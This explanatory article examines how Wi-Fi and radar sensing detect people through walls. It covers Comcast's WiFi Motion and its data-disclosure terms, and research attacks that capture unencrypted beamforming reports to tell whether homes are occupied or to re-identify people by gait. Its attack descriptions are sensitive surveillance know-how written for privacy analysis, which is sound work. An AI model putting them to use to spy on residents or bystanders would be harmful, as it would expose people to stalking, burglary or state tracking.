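# Radio sensing and the privacy of bystanders, alone and combined with cameras

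## How radio signals reveal people who carry no device

Radio sensing means inferring facts about people or objects from how they change radio signals. A Wi-Fi router or a small radar fills a room with radio waves, and anyone in the room reflects, absorbs or blocks some of them. A receiver that tracks those changes can detect a person's presence, direction of movement and sometimes breathing rate. Engineers call this device-free sensing when the person carries no transmitter. It works equally well on the householder who bought the equipment and on bystanders, meaning people who are sensed but did not choose to use the system, such as a guest, a neighbour or somebody walking past.

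Specialists start from the same physics but disagree about what it means for privacy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Path to Diversity*, a tutorial for engineers, that Wi-Fi sensing, unlike a camera, "inherently preserves user privacy". Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, a study of recognising people by Wi-Fi, call the same ability an attack on privacy that is stealthier than video surveillance. Others doubt that results from small groups of volunteers in one prepared room would hold in ordinary buildings.

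### What a body does to a radio wave

When a radio wave reaches skin, part of it reflects and part enters. *Human Exposure to Radiofrequency Energy above 6 GHz* (Hirata, Kodera and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for a simplified case in which the wave strikes a flat block of dry skin head-on. At 6 GHz, close to the frequencies of modern Wi-Fi, about 47% of the power enters the skin and the rest reflects. Absorption drops to roughly a third of its surface value within 3.7 mm. Real bodies are curved and layered, so the proportions vary, but a person still acts as a moving reflector and blocks signals from reaching whatever is behind them.

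Many walls are much more transparent to radio signals than people are. In *Wideband Penetration Loss through Building Materials and Partitions*, Shakya, Ying and colleagues (2024) measured how much ten common materials in a New York university building weakened a 6.75 GHz signal. They express the loss in decibels, a scale on which every 10 dB is a tenfold drop in power. A plasterboard wall weakened the signal by 2.1 dB, letting through about 60% of the power. A solid wooden door weakened it by 5.8 dB, letting through about a quarter, and 22 cm of painted cinderblock weakened it by 13.4 dB. The same signal loses 49 dB crossing the first metre of open air between two antennas, and Wi-Fi equipment routinely copes with that. Metal blocks much more than most walls do. A steel door weakened the signal by 43 dB, and a window with a heat-reflecting coating weakened it by about 30 dB.

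### The channel as a sum of paths

Indoors, a signal reaches the receiver many times over: once directly, and again by way of the floor, the ceiling, the furniture and any people. The receiver cannot pick out each copy as it arrives. It gets their sum, which engineers call the channel:

H(f, t) = Σₖ aₖ(t) · exp(−j2πf τₖ(t))

H is the channel at frequency f and time t. It is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the received signal relative to the transmitted one and whose angle gives its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. The index k runs over the paths. The factor aₖ(t) describes how much path k weakens the signal, along with any phase change at a reflection. The delay τₖ(t) is the length of the path divided by the speed of light, and j is the square root of −1. The exponential turns the delay into a rotation in phase, which is larger for a longer path. When the room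 is still, aₖ and τₖ are constant, so H is constant too, but a person who moves changes some of the terms and therefore changes H.

The changes are large because the wavelength is short, 6 cm at 5 GHz. Suppose the transmitter and receiver sit side by side, facing someone who is breathing. When the chest rises by 5 mm, the reflected path shortens by up to 10 mm, since the wave travels there and back. A 10 mm change is a sixth of a wavelength, so it shifts the phase of the reflected wave by about 60 degrees.

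If a person walks towards the equipment at 1 m/s, the reflected path shortens by 2 m every second, which is about 33 wavelengths at 5 GHz. The phase of the reflection therefore goes through about 33 full turns per second, a Doppler shift of 33 Hz. The receiver can measure this by comparing the phase of successive packets, so it does not have to detect a 33 Hz change in the signal's frequency directly.

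A person's movement causes a Doppler shift only if it changes the length of the signal's path from the transmitter to the person to the receiver. Someone who moves along an ellipse with the transmitter at one focus and the receiver at the other therefore produces no shift. Wang and colleagues call this motion blindness, and it is one reason designers use several pairs of devices.

The other complication is that a router and a laptop run on separate clocks. At 5 GHz, a mismatch of one part in a million produces an error of 5,000 Hz, which hides the 33 Hz frequency shift caused by a walking person. A common remedy is to divide the reading at one antenna by the reading at another on the same device. Both antennas share a clock, so the error cancels. But the division also removes the absolute phase, which is needed to measure the person's distance directly.

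### Signal strength and channel state information

The crudest measurement a receiver can record is received signal strength, a single number for a packet's total power across all paths and frequencies. Ordinary software can read it, but it can miss movements as small as breathing. In the breathing example, suppose the echo from the chest has a tenth of the amplitude of the direct signal. A 60-degree turn in the echo's phase can then change the total amplitude by about 10%, but if the two signals are nearly in step, the change is little more than 1% and is easily lost in noise.

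Device-free sensing began with measurements of signal strength. Youssef, Mah and Agrawala (2007), in *Challenges*, introduced the idea as "device-free passive localization" and tested it with two access points and two receivers. Their readings varied throughout the day and were nearly flat between 11 at night and 6 in the morning, when nobody was around. With the best settings, their method detected every movement of a test subject in a half-hour recording, with no false alarms. Wilson and Patwari (2009), in *Through-Wall Motion Tracking Using Variance-Based Radio Tomography Networks*, used 34 small radios to track an experimenter through walls. They covered 780 square feet, mapped where the links between the radios fluctuated, and located the experimenter with an average error of about three feet. Adib (2013), in *See Through Walls with Wi-Fi*, used a single three-antenna device, built from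 software radios, that worked in the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band. A wall's own reflection drowns out the faint echoes from behind it, so Adib had two antennas transmit signals whose reflections from stationary objects cancelled at the third. The remaining signal came from movement, and Adib used it to distinguish between zero, one, two and three people moving in a closed room, with precision between 85% and 100% over 80 trials.

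Channel state information (CSI) is far more detailed than signal strength. Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, and every packet opens with a training pattern that the receiver knows in advance. The receiver compares what arrived with this pattern to obtain H for each subcarrier and each pair of antennas, which it needs to correct errors in the data. The separate values also help with sensing, because the echo's phase relative to the direct signal varies across the channel. If the echo travels 3 m further than the direct signal, that phase turns through more than one and a half circles from one end of a 160 MHz channel to the other, so some subcarriers respond strongly to the chest's movement even when others barely change.

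A system can estimate the delays of the paths from the pattern across subcarriers, their directions from the differences between antennas, and the Doppler shift from the change between packets. Wider bandwidth lets it separate delays more finely. For a simple analysis to separate two paths, their lengths have to differ by nearly 2 m in a 160 MHz channel and by 15 m in the older 20 MHz channels. More elaborate algorithms can separate closer paths, but they rely on assumptions about the signal.

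In practice, CSI is hard to obtain. The network card uses it internally and then discards it, and only modified firmware or special tools for a few models can extract it. Todt and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use allow this, and note that the card most common in research dates from 2008.

### The report that Wi-Fi devices send in the open

Wi-Fi 5 and later versions provide another route to much the same information. A router with several antennas can adjust their signals so that they add up at a particular phone or laptop, a technique called beamforming. To do this the router has to know the channel as it looks from the other end. Only the phone or laptop, the client, can measure that, so the standard has the client send back a compressed report, known as beamforming feedback information (BFI). The exchange is called channel sounding. Zhang, Wang and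 colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, set it out in detail, and it comes down to five steps:

1. The router sends a short announcement that a sounding is about to start.
2. It follows with a test packet that holds no user data, only a known training pattern. The router does not steer this packet towards anyone, which *BeamSense* (2023) counts as an advantage for sensing, because signals meant for other users do not contaminate the measurement.
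3. The client compares the pattern it received with the one it expected and so obtains the CSI, a matrix Hₖ for each subcarrier k (here k counts frequencies, not paths).
4. The client compresses the matrix. It factors Hₖ into UₖΣₖVₖ†, where V describes directions at the router's antennas, U directions at its own, and Σ the strength of each combination. It keeps only the leading columns of V, converts them into two families of angles and rounds these off.
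5. The client transmits the angles to the router without encryption, together with an average signal-to-noise figure for each data stream.

The report that the client sends is small. According to *Deep Learning-based CSI Feedback in Wi-Fi Systems* (2024), the client uses either 5 and 7 bits or 7 and 9 bits for the two kinds of angle. If the router has four antennas and the client receives two streams, each frequency requires ten angles, five of each kind, for a total of 60 or 80 bits. Neighbouring frequencies can share one set of angles.

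The review *Wi-Fi* (2025) explains that encryption is left out because the added delay would leave the router with an outdated picture of the channel. It suggests an interval of 10 ms between soundings, but real equipment may be much slower. In a test with steady traffic, Todt and colleagues collected about 10 reports a second, compared with roughly 285 CSI readings. That rate is high enough to track breathing but too low to follow a 33 Hz Doppler shift directly.

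Compression discards the overall strength of the channel and its absolute phase, so BFI is a poor guide to distance. It also removes a good deal of noise. A clock error that shifts the phase at every antenna by the same amount ends up in U, which the client never sends, and rounding hides small jitters. Wang and colleagues therefore find BFI steadier than raw CSI, though coarser and more irregular in time.

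Using BFI alone, Zhang and colleagues' system, BeamLens, estimated the three-dimensional positions of people's joints with an average error of 8.64 cm and identified their activity correctly 90% of the time. The team used commercial routers, but rearranged the antennas and set up two links, one with its antennas in a horizontal row and the other in a vertical row, with the person moving between them. A single router on a shelf does not provide a comparable view, so the result is better evidence of what BFI reports can contain than of what they reveal in a typical home.

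CSI and BFI also cover different parts of a room. The CSI that a device collects from a router's transmissions describes the space between the router and that device. BFI describes the space between the router and each client, and any Wi-Fi receiver in range can record BFI reports from all the clients at once without the network password.

### Radar and micro-Doppler

A radar sends out a signal designed for measurement and times the echo against its own clock, so it avoids errors from mismatched clocks and can measure distance directly. It also usually has much more bandwidth than Wi-Fi. The through-wall radars that Adib described used about 2 GHz, enough to separate reflectors whose distances from the radar differ by 7.5 cm. A radar confined to a 160 MHz Wi-Fi channel could separate them only if those distances differed by at least about 94 cm.

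A fine enough record of speed shows the separate movements of a walking person's torso and limbs. The torso produces a steady Doppler shift, and the arms and legs add a pattern that repeats with each stride, called micro-Doppler. *RadHARSimulator V1* (2025), a program that models radar echoes from human activities, shows a broad shift from the torso with the periodic traces of the limbs on top of it. These traces are fainter and less distinct when the program simulates a wall in the way.

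The Doppler shift is 2/λ times the speed towards or away from the radar, where λ is the wavelength, so in the walking example at 5 GHz, a foot that swings forward 2 m/s faster than the torso adds 67 Hz to the torso's 33 Hz. *Represent Micro-Doppler Signature in Orders* (2026) derives the outer edge of the pattern from how often the person steps, how long the thigh and calf are, and how far they swing. Those quantities differ between people and make up much of a person's gait, or characteristic way of walking, so researchers treat gait as a biometric trait that radio might pick up. CSI yields a rougher version of the same pattern when the readings are frequent enough.

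### Sensing bodies and collecting device identifiers

People often confuse device-free sensing with an older form of radio tracking that relies on device identifiers. A device identifier is a code that a phone, watch, earbud or car part broadcasts, which lets a receiver recognise the device again. The receiver reads the code and notes the time and place, without analysing reflections.

Tile sells small Bluetooth tags for finding lost keys and bags. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) found that the 2022 Mate model put the same hardware address in every broadcast the researchers recorded, so a network of receivers in stations or city centres could follow a tag from place to place. *Location Privacy Threats and Protections in 6G Vehicular Networks* (2023) describes how tyre-pressure sensors in cars also broadcast their own distinct codes. A roadside receiver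 can pick up these codes from up to 40 metres away, according to *Evaluation of Attack Vectors and Risks in Automobiles and Road Infrastructure* (2020).

Identifier collection detects anyone carrying a transmitter, including passengers in somebody else's car and people who have forgotten there is a tag in their bag, but it misses small children and visitors who came without a phone. Device-free sensing detects them too, along with anyone else whose body disturbs a measured path, such as a partner or flatmate who had no say in buying the system, a guest on the sofa, a cleaner, a neighbour behind a plasterboard wall, or a pedestrian outside a café window. Sensing with BFI still requires a client device in the room, but the device can belong to anyone. One visitor's laptop may supply reports that can be used to detect everybody sitting between it and the router.

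Leaving a phone at home protects only against tracking by the phone's identifier, because the body still reflects radio signals. Even that protection can be partial if an observer combines both methods. Todt and colleagues consider an observer who uses a phone's hardware address to label recordings of its owner's gait on ordinary days, then looks for the same gait when the owner has deliberately left the phone behind, for instance to attend a protest.

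A closed door blocks a camera but does little against either kind of radio capture. A broadcast identifier crosses a wooden door once and loses about 6 dB. A radar echo crosses it twice and loses about 12 dB, which leaves 7% of the power, so the door shortens the range at which a radar outside can work. The door does even less against BFI when the router and the client are both in the room with the person. The client has already made its measurement and digitized it before the report reaches the door, so a receiver in the corridor that can decode the packet gets exactly the angles the client sent.

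## The case that radio sensing protects privacy better than cameras

An indoor camera records everything in front of it, including much that its owner does not need. Someone who buys one to find out whether a door opened at night also gets pictures of children in their pyjamas and of the letters on the table. If those pictures leak, any stranger can understand them. Developers of radio sensing offer to detect the door opening without taking pictures, and Wang and colleagues call Wi-Fi sensing inherently private in this sense. According to TidBITS's *Comcast Turns Wi-Fi Gateways into Motion Detectors*, the Wireless Broadband Alliance, an industry group, also promotes the technology as more private than cameras, which the article describes as "probably true".

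### Why a radio sensor cannot photograph anyone

The claim has a firm basis in physics. An instrument that forms images blurs together any two points closer than about λR/D, where λ is the wavelength, R the distance to the subject and D the width of the lens or antenna array. With visible light, a lens 2 mm wide can separate details less than 1 mm apart from 3 m away, which is more than enough to recognise a face. At that distance, a 5 GHz router whose antennas span 20 cm blurs together points less than about 90 cm apart. A 60 GHz radar has a much shorter wavelength, 5 mm, but if its antennas span only 3 cm, it still blurs together points less than about half a metre apart. Neither device can collect enough detail to make out a face or read an envelope, even with new software.

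Radio sensors also work in the dark, because they supply their own signal. Infrared cameras do too, but they still take pictures.

The blur hides appearance much more than movement. A 5 GHz signal that cannot separate a nose from an ear still registers the rise and fall of a chest. Software trained on the structure of human bodies can also recover posture more finely than the blur suggests. BeamLens, for example, located people's joints to within about 9 cm. A stranger who obtained a radio recording would therefore see no face, but with suitable software might still work out what the person recorded was doing.

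### Falls and breathing

The argument is most persuasive in rooms where people undress or sleep. An older person who falls in the bathroom may lie there for hours, yet few people would accept a camera there to alert someone. A pendant with an alarm button needs no camera, but it is useless if the wearer has taken it off to wash or is unconscious. A radio sensor can detect the fall without the person having to wear or press anything.

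A 60 GHz radar on a bathroom ceiling can detect falls by measuring speed. Someone who sits down at 1 m/s produces a Doppler shift of 400 Hz, while someone who falls at 3 m/s produces 1,200 Hz. The radar can raise an alarm when a shift near 1,200 Hz is followed by no further movement. It can also check for breathing, because a 5 mm rise of the chest shifts the phase of the echo by two full cycles. In a bedroom, blankets that hide the sleeper's chest from a camera let most of a radio signal through.

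The carer only needs an alarm, and the system can discard the measurements behind it. But the carer has no picture to check, so somebody has to telephone or visit to find out whether the person fell or just sat down heavily.

Comcast, one of the largest internet providers in the United States, has suggested that the Wi-Fi sensing in its routers could eventually support services to help people age in place, TechSpot reports, though what it sells today is much simpler.

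### Comcast's WiFi Motion

On 18 August 2026 Comcast launched Xfinity Shield, a package of security features for its internet customers that includes WiFi Motion. Comcast (2026) describes WiFi Motion in its press release as a way to detect movement at home "without cameras or traditional motion detectors". Some customers had been offered the feature since 2025, but the launch extended it to a much larger group at no extra charge. The Next Web covered the launch under the title *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*.

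The feature works only with Comcast's newer gateways, which combine a modem and a router. 9to5Mac's *Comcast just turned millions of Xfinity routers into motion sensors* lists the Technicolor XB7, XB8, XB9, XB10, MXB1 and XER10. Customers who use their own router cannot turn the feature on.

WiFi Motion is off by default. According to Comcast's set-up instructions for the 2025 version, the subscriber turns the feature on in the Xfinity app, ticks a box to accept the service agreement and privacy policy, and chooses up to three devices for the gateway to work with. SlashGear's *Millions Of Comcast Routers Are Now Wi-Fi Powered Motion Detectors* puts the limit at five by September 2026. The devices have to stay in one place with the power on, so subscribers can use a smart speaker or a thermostat but not a phone.

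Each device forms an oval sensing area with the gateway, and anyone who moves inside the oval disturbs the signal between the two. The app then sends an alert that names the device but does not give an exact location, although a subscriber who knows that device is in the spare room can make a good guess. According to Comcast's FAQ, the app sends one alert when movement begins and waits two minutes after the movement stops before sending another.

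The subscriber can choose how much movement triggers an alert. At high sensitivity a wave of the hand may be enough, at medium it takes someone walking through the room, and at low it takes something like a person dancing or several people walking around. By default, according to the list of questions, the system responds to even small movements. Comcast suggests high sensitivity for detached houses, medium for homes that share a wall with neighbours and low for apartment buildings. This advice is meant to spare customers irrelevant alerts, but it also implies that WiFi Motion can detect people next door, who cannot see or change the setting that determines whether it reports them.

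Subscribers can also filter out pets up to about 40 pounds (18 kg), though Comcast warns that the filter cannot always distinguish a pet from a child of similar weight. Filtered movements are left out of the alerts and the event history, but the gateway still detects them and the app still shows them live. Privacy here depends on what the system keeps and displays as well as what the radio can measure.

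Comcast's system keeps a modest amount of data. The app shows seven days of past motion events, and SlashGear reports that Comcast stores the data in its cloud for seven days. At the launch, The Circuit, a security trade magazine, found nothing in Comcast's documentation about what the company retained or for how long. The app's seven-day history does not by itself answer this, because a company can keep records that its customers can no longer see. Even seven days of times and device names can show when a household gets up, goes to bed and leaves the house empty.

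Comcast states that WiFi Motion is not a home security service, that nobody monitors it professionally, and that walls, building materials and the position of the devices can all limit what it detects. In an interview with The Verge, quoted by TechSpot, Comcast executive Kohposh Kuda was more confident and called the protection "adequate" for the average household.

### The disclosure clause and Comcast's reply

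The terms on Comcast's support page drew more criticism than the sensing itself. Where the law allows it, they let Comcast pass WiFi Motion data to third parties "without further notice" to the customer in a law-enforcement investigation or proceeding, in a dispute to which Comcast is a party, or under a court order or subpoena. The clause was on the page in April 2025, more than a year before the national launch, but it attracted wide attention only after TechCrunch reported it in August 2026.

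The clause lists investigations separately from court orders and subpoenas, so as written it does not require a court order for every disclosure to the police. The second situation allows Comcast to use a customer's movement records in its own legal disputes, which is unusual for a motion detector. The Register, as quoted by The Next Web, noted that Comcast did not specify what information it might hand over or which third parties other than the police might receive it. The clause permits some disclosures without banning others, so it does not support 9to5Mac's inference that Comcast would not sell the data to advertisers.

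On 5 September SlashGear quoted a narrower statement from Comcast, which said the company may have to hand over the information if it receives a subpoena, a warrant, a court order or some other "lawful legal process". The statement does not mention disputes involving Comcast or investigations without legal process, and it describes disclosure as something the law may require of any technology company.

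The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*, wrote that Comcast's motion-detection feature "sounds like a great surveillance tool". Alex Blake of TechRadar worried that a later update could turn it on by default, and that burglars might want to steal data showing when homes are empty. According to The Next Web, Comcast's main answer is that the feature cannot identify people and does not track their exact movements. The company also says it does not monitor the alerts. It did not respond to CNET's request for comment, and Gizmodo's *Millions of Comcast WiFi Routers Can Now Tell When You’re Moving Around* reports no immediate reply.

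Comcast's statement that the feature cannot identify people is credible for the present product, which reports only movement. TidBITS objects that this is Comcast's choice, not a limit of the technology, because researchers have recognised volunteers from Wi-Fi signals. The difference matters to customers mainly over time, because a company can change how a gateway analyses radio signals by sending it new software, whereas a camera's lens determines much of what it can ever record.

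### Other products in the home

Households could buy radio sensing before Comcast sold it. Plume, which supplies home Wi-Fi systems, has offered it since 2020, according to The Next Web. Linksys, a router maker, introduced a similar service in 2021 and later dropped it. Radio sensing has also spread to lighting and alarms. The smart-bulb brand WiZ added Wi-Fi sensing in 2023, and Philips Hue has since introduced lights that detect motion through Zigbee, a low-power radio system for linking household devices. The alarm company ADT has bought Origin Wireless, a pioneer of the technique.

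These products differ in the data they need to store or send. A lamp that switches on when somebody enters a room can respond to the disturbance in the radio signal and discard the measurement immediately. A service that alerts an absent owner has to send a message out of the house, and one that shows a week of activity has to keep a record. The claim that radio sensing is private is therefore strongest for the lamp, because its measurements never need to leave the room.

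### Whether the alternative was a camera

In any one room, Comcast's WiFi Motion collects far less than a camera would, so a family that replaces a bedroom camera with it gains privacy. Comcast's Shield Select upgrade, at $15 a month, adds cloud video storage and an indoor camera whose software distinguishes people, pets, vehicles and packages. If a thief obtained a week of motion events from one household and a week of video from another, the second household and its guests would have much more to worry about.

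Radio sensing compares less favourably with cameras across a whole home. A camera sees one room, while Comcast's sensing areas can cross several rooms and floors. People who would never put a camera in a bedroom may see no harm in an oval sensing area that runs through it. Because radio sensing is acceptable in private rooms, more of those rooms are likely to have some kind of sensor in them.

Many homes also had no camera to replace. WiFi Motion costs nothing extra and needs no new equipment, so it will appeal to people who would otherwise have had no monitoring at all. People who want a motion detector can buy an ordinary infrared one, which responds to body heat, takes no pictures and does not detect people through walls. The reason to choose Wi-Fi sensing over an infrared detector is therefore convenience more than privacy.

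Radio sensing may even lead some households to buy a camera. A TidBITS reader stopped using WiFi Motion because, if it sent an alert during a holiday, there would be no good way to find out what had happened. The reader described it as "enough information to cause concern, but not enough to be useful". SlashGear recommends security cameras to people who want to know who was there. One reader's experience doesn't show what millions of customers will do, but Comcast does sell the camera as an upgrade, and a household that buys it has both kinds of sensor.

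### Who agrees for everyone in range

Comcast describes WiFi Motion as opt-in, but only the subscriber has that choice, not the other people in the home. Comcast's marketing page *Detect Movement in Your Home with WiFi Motion* suggests setting up a sensing area near the front door to learn whether the children got home from school on time. Parents can reasonably decide that for young children, but it is harder to see why one adult should decide it for a partner, a lodger or a visiting friend. Yet under the published set-up steps, only the person holding the phone has to agree. Comcast's terms make that person responsible for complying with any applicable laws.

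The same problem arises in care. The developers' best example is a woman who chooses radar over a camera for her own bathroom, because she is deciding for herself between the two. But often a relative or a care home makes the decision, and the sensor also registers the aide who comes to help her wash. Another TidBITS reader described a relative's building for older people, where every apartment has motion detection. The reader had found no dedicated detectors, only a small unmarked box attached to the Comcast equipment, and had heard second-hand that this box detected the motion.

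## The case that radio sensing is covert surveillance

Someone who suspects a camera can look for the lens, stay out of its view or cover it. None of this works against a radio sensor, which can be on the other side of a wall and gives off no light or sound. The sensor may be a router, which visitors expect to find in any home or café, and a router that reports movement can look the same as one that only carries data.

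Todt and colleagues think this makes Wi-Fi more worrying than CCTV. People know what a camera is for, and laws may restrict its use, but they associate a router with getting online. Todt told the journalist Dumé that wireless networks "are invisible and raise no suspicion" (*Is your WiFi spying on you?*, 2025).

Some engineers who promote the technology accept part of this argument. Wang and colleagues call Wi-Fi sensing inherently private, but in the same tutorial they warn that attackers can use unencrypted BFI to work out whether a building is occupied or what somebody is typing. These statements are consistent only if privacy means that nobody takes pictures.

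### The inverse panopticon

Todt and colleagues call Wi-Fi surveillance an "inverse panopticon". Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison he designed in the late 18th century, let guards in a central tower see into every cell. Prisoners could not tell whether a guard was looking, so they had to behave as if one always was. Under Wi-Fi surveillance, people behave as if nobody is watching while somebody secretly tracks them. This secrecy means the surveillance cannot deter people, but it reveals behavior they would otherwise have hidden.

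Their example is a protest under an oppressive government. The protesters avoid streets with cameras but walk past a coffee shop without thinking about its Wi-Fi, and the state records how each of them disturbs the signal. When one of them later passes the same shop on an ordinary walk, the state's militia is waiting.

Covert radio sensing works only as long as people don't know about it. If protesters came to believe that any router might be recording them, they would be like the inmates of Bentham's original prison, who couldn't tell whether they were being watched, and some would stay at home even if no one was recording.

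The state in this example needs only to recognise that two recordings show the same person, which is called re-identification and doesn't require the protester's name. Todt and colleagues compare this to seeing the same passenger on the bus every morning without knowing their name. The harm comes from linking a compromising recording to a harmless one, because the militia can then stop the person in the street and find out their name.

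A home address often reveals who lives there. If a sensor detects one person moving around a house where a woman lives alone, a stalker who knows her address can tell it is her. A burglar only needs to know whether anyone is home. The protest scenario depends on recognising individuals in a busy street, which Todt and colleagues' test with volunteers in a prepared space does not show is possible. Stalking and burglary may only require detecting that someone is present, for which the evidence is stronger.

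### Who can sense whom

The owner of a router is well placed to sense customers, staff and people outside the window. In Dumé's article, Todt gives the example of a café whose network could identify someone who regularly passes by, without their noticing, which would let authorities or companies recognise them later. In practice, most owners see only what the manufacturer's app shows them.

An internet provider can reach far more people without attacking anything, because it already controls the software in its customers' routers. *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs on more than 10 million routers for large providers in the United States and Europe and detects movement, even through walls. Its sensing ability is much more limited than its reach. The developers still find it hard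 to tell several people in a home apart, though they reduced the rate of false alarms from pets and other non-human movement from 63.1% to 8.4%. To save bandwidth, they also cut the amount of CSI the system transmits by 99.72%, which leaves less raw data for anyone outside the home to keep.

Someone who takes over a device inside a building gains a sensor that the occupants bought and plugged in. Todt and colleagues mention badly maintained gadgets such as Wi-Fi coffee makers. Their experiment used equipment they had installed, so it did not test this kind of takeover.

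An outsider who only listens transmits nothing, so the occupants have no sign of the intrusion. The outsider could be a neighbour with a laptop or a thief who has hidden a receiver near the house. Security researchers have concentrated on this case because it requires so little from the attacker.

### What CSI and BFI demand of an outsider

The two Wi-Fi measurements make very different demands on someone outside the building, as Todt and colleagues' comparison shows:

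| | CSI | BFI |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | One of a few chip models, with modified firmware or special tools | Any Wi-Fi card that can record other devices' packets |
| Position | At the end of the path to be sensed | Anywhere in range of the packets |
| Viewpoints from one receiver | One, between the router and the receiver | One for each client that sends reports |
| Network password | Not needed | Not needed |
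| Share of deployed devices (2023) | Under 6% allow extraction | Over half support it |

The percentages come from a city-scale measurement in *Enabling Ubiquitous WiFi Sensing with Beamforming Reports* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and are now out of date. An outsider who wants CSI can buy a suitable card, so the 6% figure is mainly a limit on how many existing devices an intruder could take over and use. With BFI, the occupants' own devices send the reports, so the share of devices that support it indicates how many homes are exposed. That share has probably grown since 2023 as people have replaced old equipment. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all modern Wi-Fi devices support it.

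The team also approximated the part of the CSI that BFI leaves out, using captured reports and the signal-quality figures sent with them. They tried this against security systems that use CSI to authenticate devices and people or to generate secret keys. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on a single attempt when the client had one antenna, and 73% of the time within five attempts when it had several. The success rate for sensing a bystander might be higher or lower.

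### Finding out whether anyone is at home

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues turned other people's Wi-Fi devices into motion sensors in *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2020). A person moving near a smart speaker disturbs its signal more than a person two rooms away. An outsider who knows roughly where each device is can therefore tell from fluctuations in its signal which room is occupied. The researchers estimated the devices' locations from signal strength while walking past with an Android phone, then used the phone to record the fluctuations from a fixed spot near the wall.

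They tested this at 11 offices and homes with 31 Wi-Fi devices and collected more than 41 hours of readings. With one device in each room, the phone detected people in the right room 80.6% of the time, and 3.6% of its reports of an occupied room were wrong. With four devices per room, it detected them 99.7% of the time, but 10.7% of those reports were wrong.

The method could not identify people or their activities, and it sometimes detected cats and dogs as people. Thick concrete outer walls could block it, and the phone needed modified firmware. It also relied on devices sending packets frequently. Even when the researchers knew which room a device was in, detection using only that device fell from 86.8% to 69.3% if it sent just one packet a second.

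In *Lend Me Your Beam*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used BFI to overcome some of these limits. Their attack, LeakyBeam, ran on an ordinary laptop with no external antenna. BFI reports are digital, so the outer wall can stop them from arriving but doesn't distort the data in those that get through. LeakyBeam first checks for the large fluctuations caused by movement, then for the faint, regular pattern of breathing.

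The team tested eight router models in three environments, with the client devices in three positions in each. Volunteers moved around in a third of the 30-second recordings and kept still in another third. The rest were of empty homes. LeakyBeam correctly identified 82.7% of the occupied recordings and 96.7% of the empty ones. Without the search for breathing, it identified 57.9% of the occupied ones.

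The researchers also tested one of the routers with the laptop at increasing distances from the building. At 20 metres, the average of the two success rates was still 88.3%. At 25 metres, the average fell sharply because the laptop no longer picked up the packets, although a better antenna might extend the range.

On the same laptop, the researchers also tried the CSI method from *Et Tu Alexa?*. Its accuracy was only 68.3% just outside the building and no better than chance at 5 metres. One reason is that it detects only movement, so it missed people who kept still. Walls may be another reason. At nine of the 11 sites in the earlier study, the experimenters walked along an indoor corridor, so the signals may have had less to pass through. The earlier success rates are therefore a poor guide to what someone in the street could detect with CSI.

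A burglar using LeakyBeam would most want to avoid mistaking an occupied house for an empty one. If a house is occupied half the time, the published rates imply that about 15% of LeakyBeam's "empty" readings would be wrong. Listening for longer might not help if someone is asleep far from any Wi-Fi device. In the tests, LeakyBeam detected a person walking as far as 7 metres from the Wi-Fi client, but its success rate for someone sitting 4 metres away was 86.7%. A robot vacuum could also make an empty house seem occupied.

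The researchers also made a first attempt at tracking. Using a receiver outside a two-storey building with one client device in each of five rooms, they followed a volunteer from room to room for ten minutes. This required knowing where the devices were, which a real outsider would first have to work out.

### Breathing and heartbeat

Sitting still offers little protection, because breathing still moves the chest. *WiFiLeaks* (2024) describes an attack that uses ordinary mobile devices to detect a motionless person through a wall. With the transmitter and monitoring device 20 metres apart, the attack detected a person who was present 83.33% of the time and never reported a person when nobody was there.

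A person's breathing and heart rates reveal more than their presence does. In *PulseFi*, Kocheta, Bhatia and Obraczka (2025) estimated both rates from CSI, using their own recordings from cheap ESP32 microcontrollers and a dataset of 118 people recorded with the Raspberry Pi 4B. They also detected apnea, or pauses in breathing. PulseFi is a health monitor for people who want one, so its results show that inexpensive hardware can capture vital signs, but not that a stranger could do so from next door.

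Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *PrivyWave*, argue that a router or smart speaker could covertly collect these signals and expose a person's stress or emotional state. Judging by their own figures, this still seems difficult. They tested millimetre-wave radar, which works at 3 to 5 metres, on 13 people at distances of up to 1.5 metres. They used decoy movements to mislead other sensors, but equipped a radar authorised to read the heartbeat to filter them out. Even that radar was wrong by an average of 5.8 beats per minute. That is accurate enough to distinguish rest from vigorous exercise, but the error could hide a small rise caused by an awkward question.

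For now, the more realistic threat to a stranger is that their breathing reveals their presence. Even if a person hiding from a violent former partner switched off the lights and kept quiet, a receiver outside might still detect them.

### Whether anyone has used it this way

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal or a state agency using device-free Wi-Fi sensing to spy on someone. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor's machine-written entry on the subject, *AI-Powered WiFi Systems Enable Through-Wall Human Detection, Raising Privacy and Surveillance Concerns* (2026), describes risks from military and police use but identifies no victim.

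State agencies already use radar to sense people through walls. Police SWAT teams, border patrol and the military all have it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Wi-Fi sensing became usable tech* (2024). This shows that agencies want the ability, but one that has radar has little need for Wi-Fi when planning a raid. Wi-Fi would be useful to agencies for monitoring many places over a long period without sending anyone to them. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, has raised concerns about such use by states, particularly against activists.

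Criminals have easier options too. A burglar can ring the doorbell or watch for lights, and Todt concedes in Dumé's article that security services and cybercriminals have much simpler ways to track people, such as CCTV and video doorbells. Even a nosy neighbour with radio equipment may not need device-free sensing. In the bachelor's thesis *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, Burgiel (2025) put three receivers in one room of a five-room flat and recorded the encrypted traffic from devices in the other rooms. From the timing and strength of the signals, Burgiel could infer when the resident was sleeping, working or watching television, and could study a guest's visit. This method tracks devices, so device-free sensing would add most when the target carries none.

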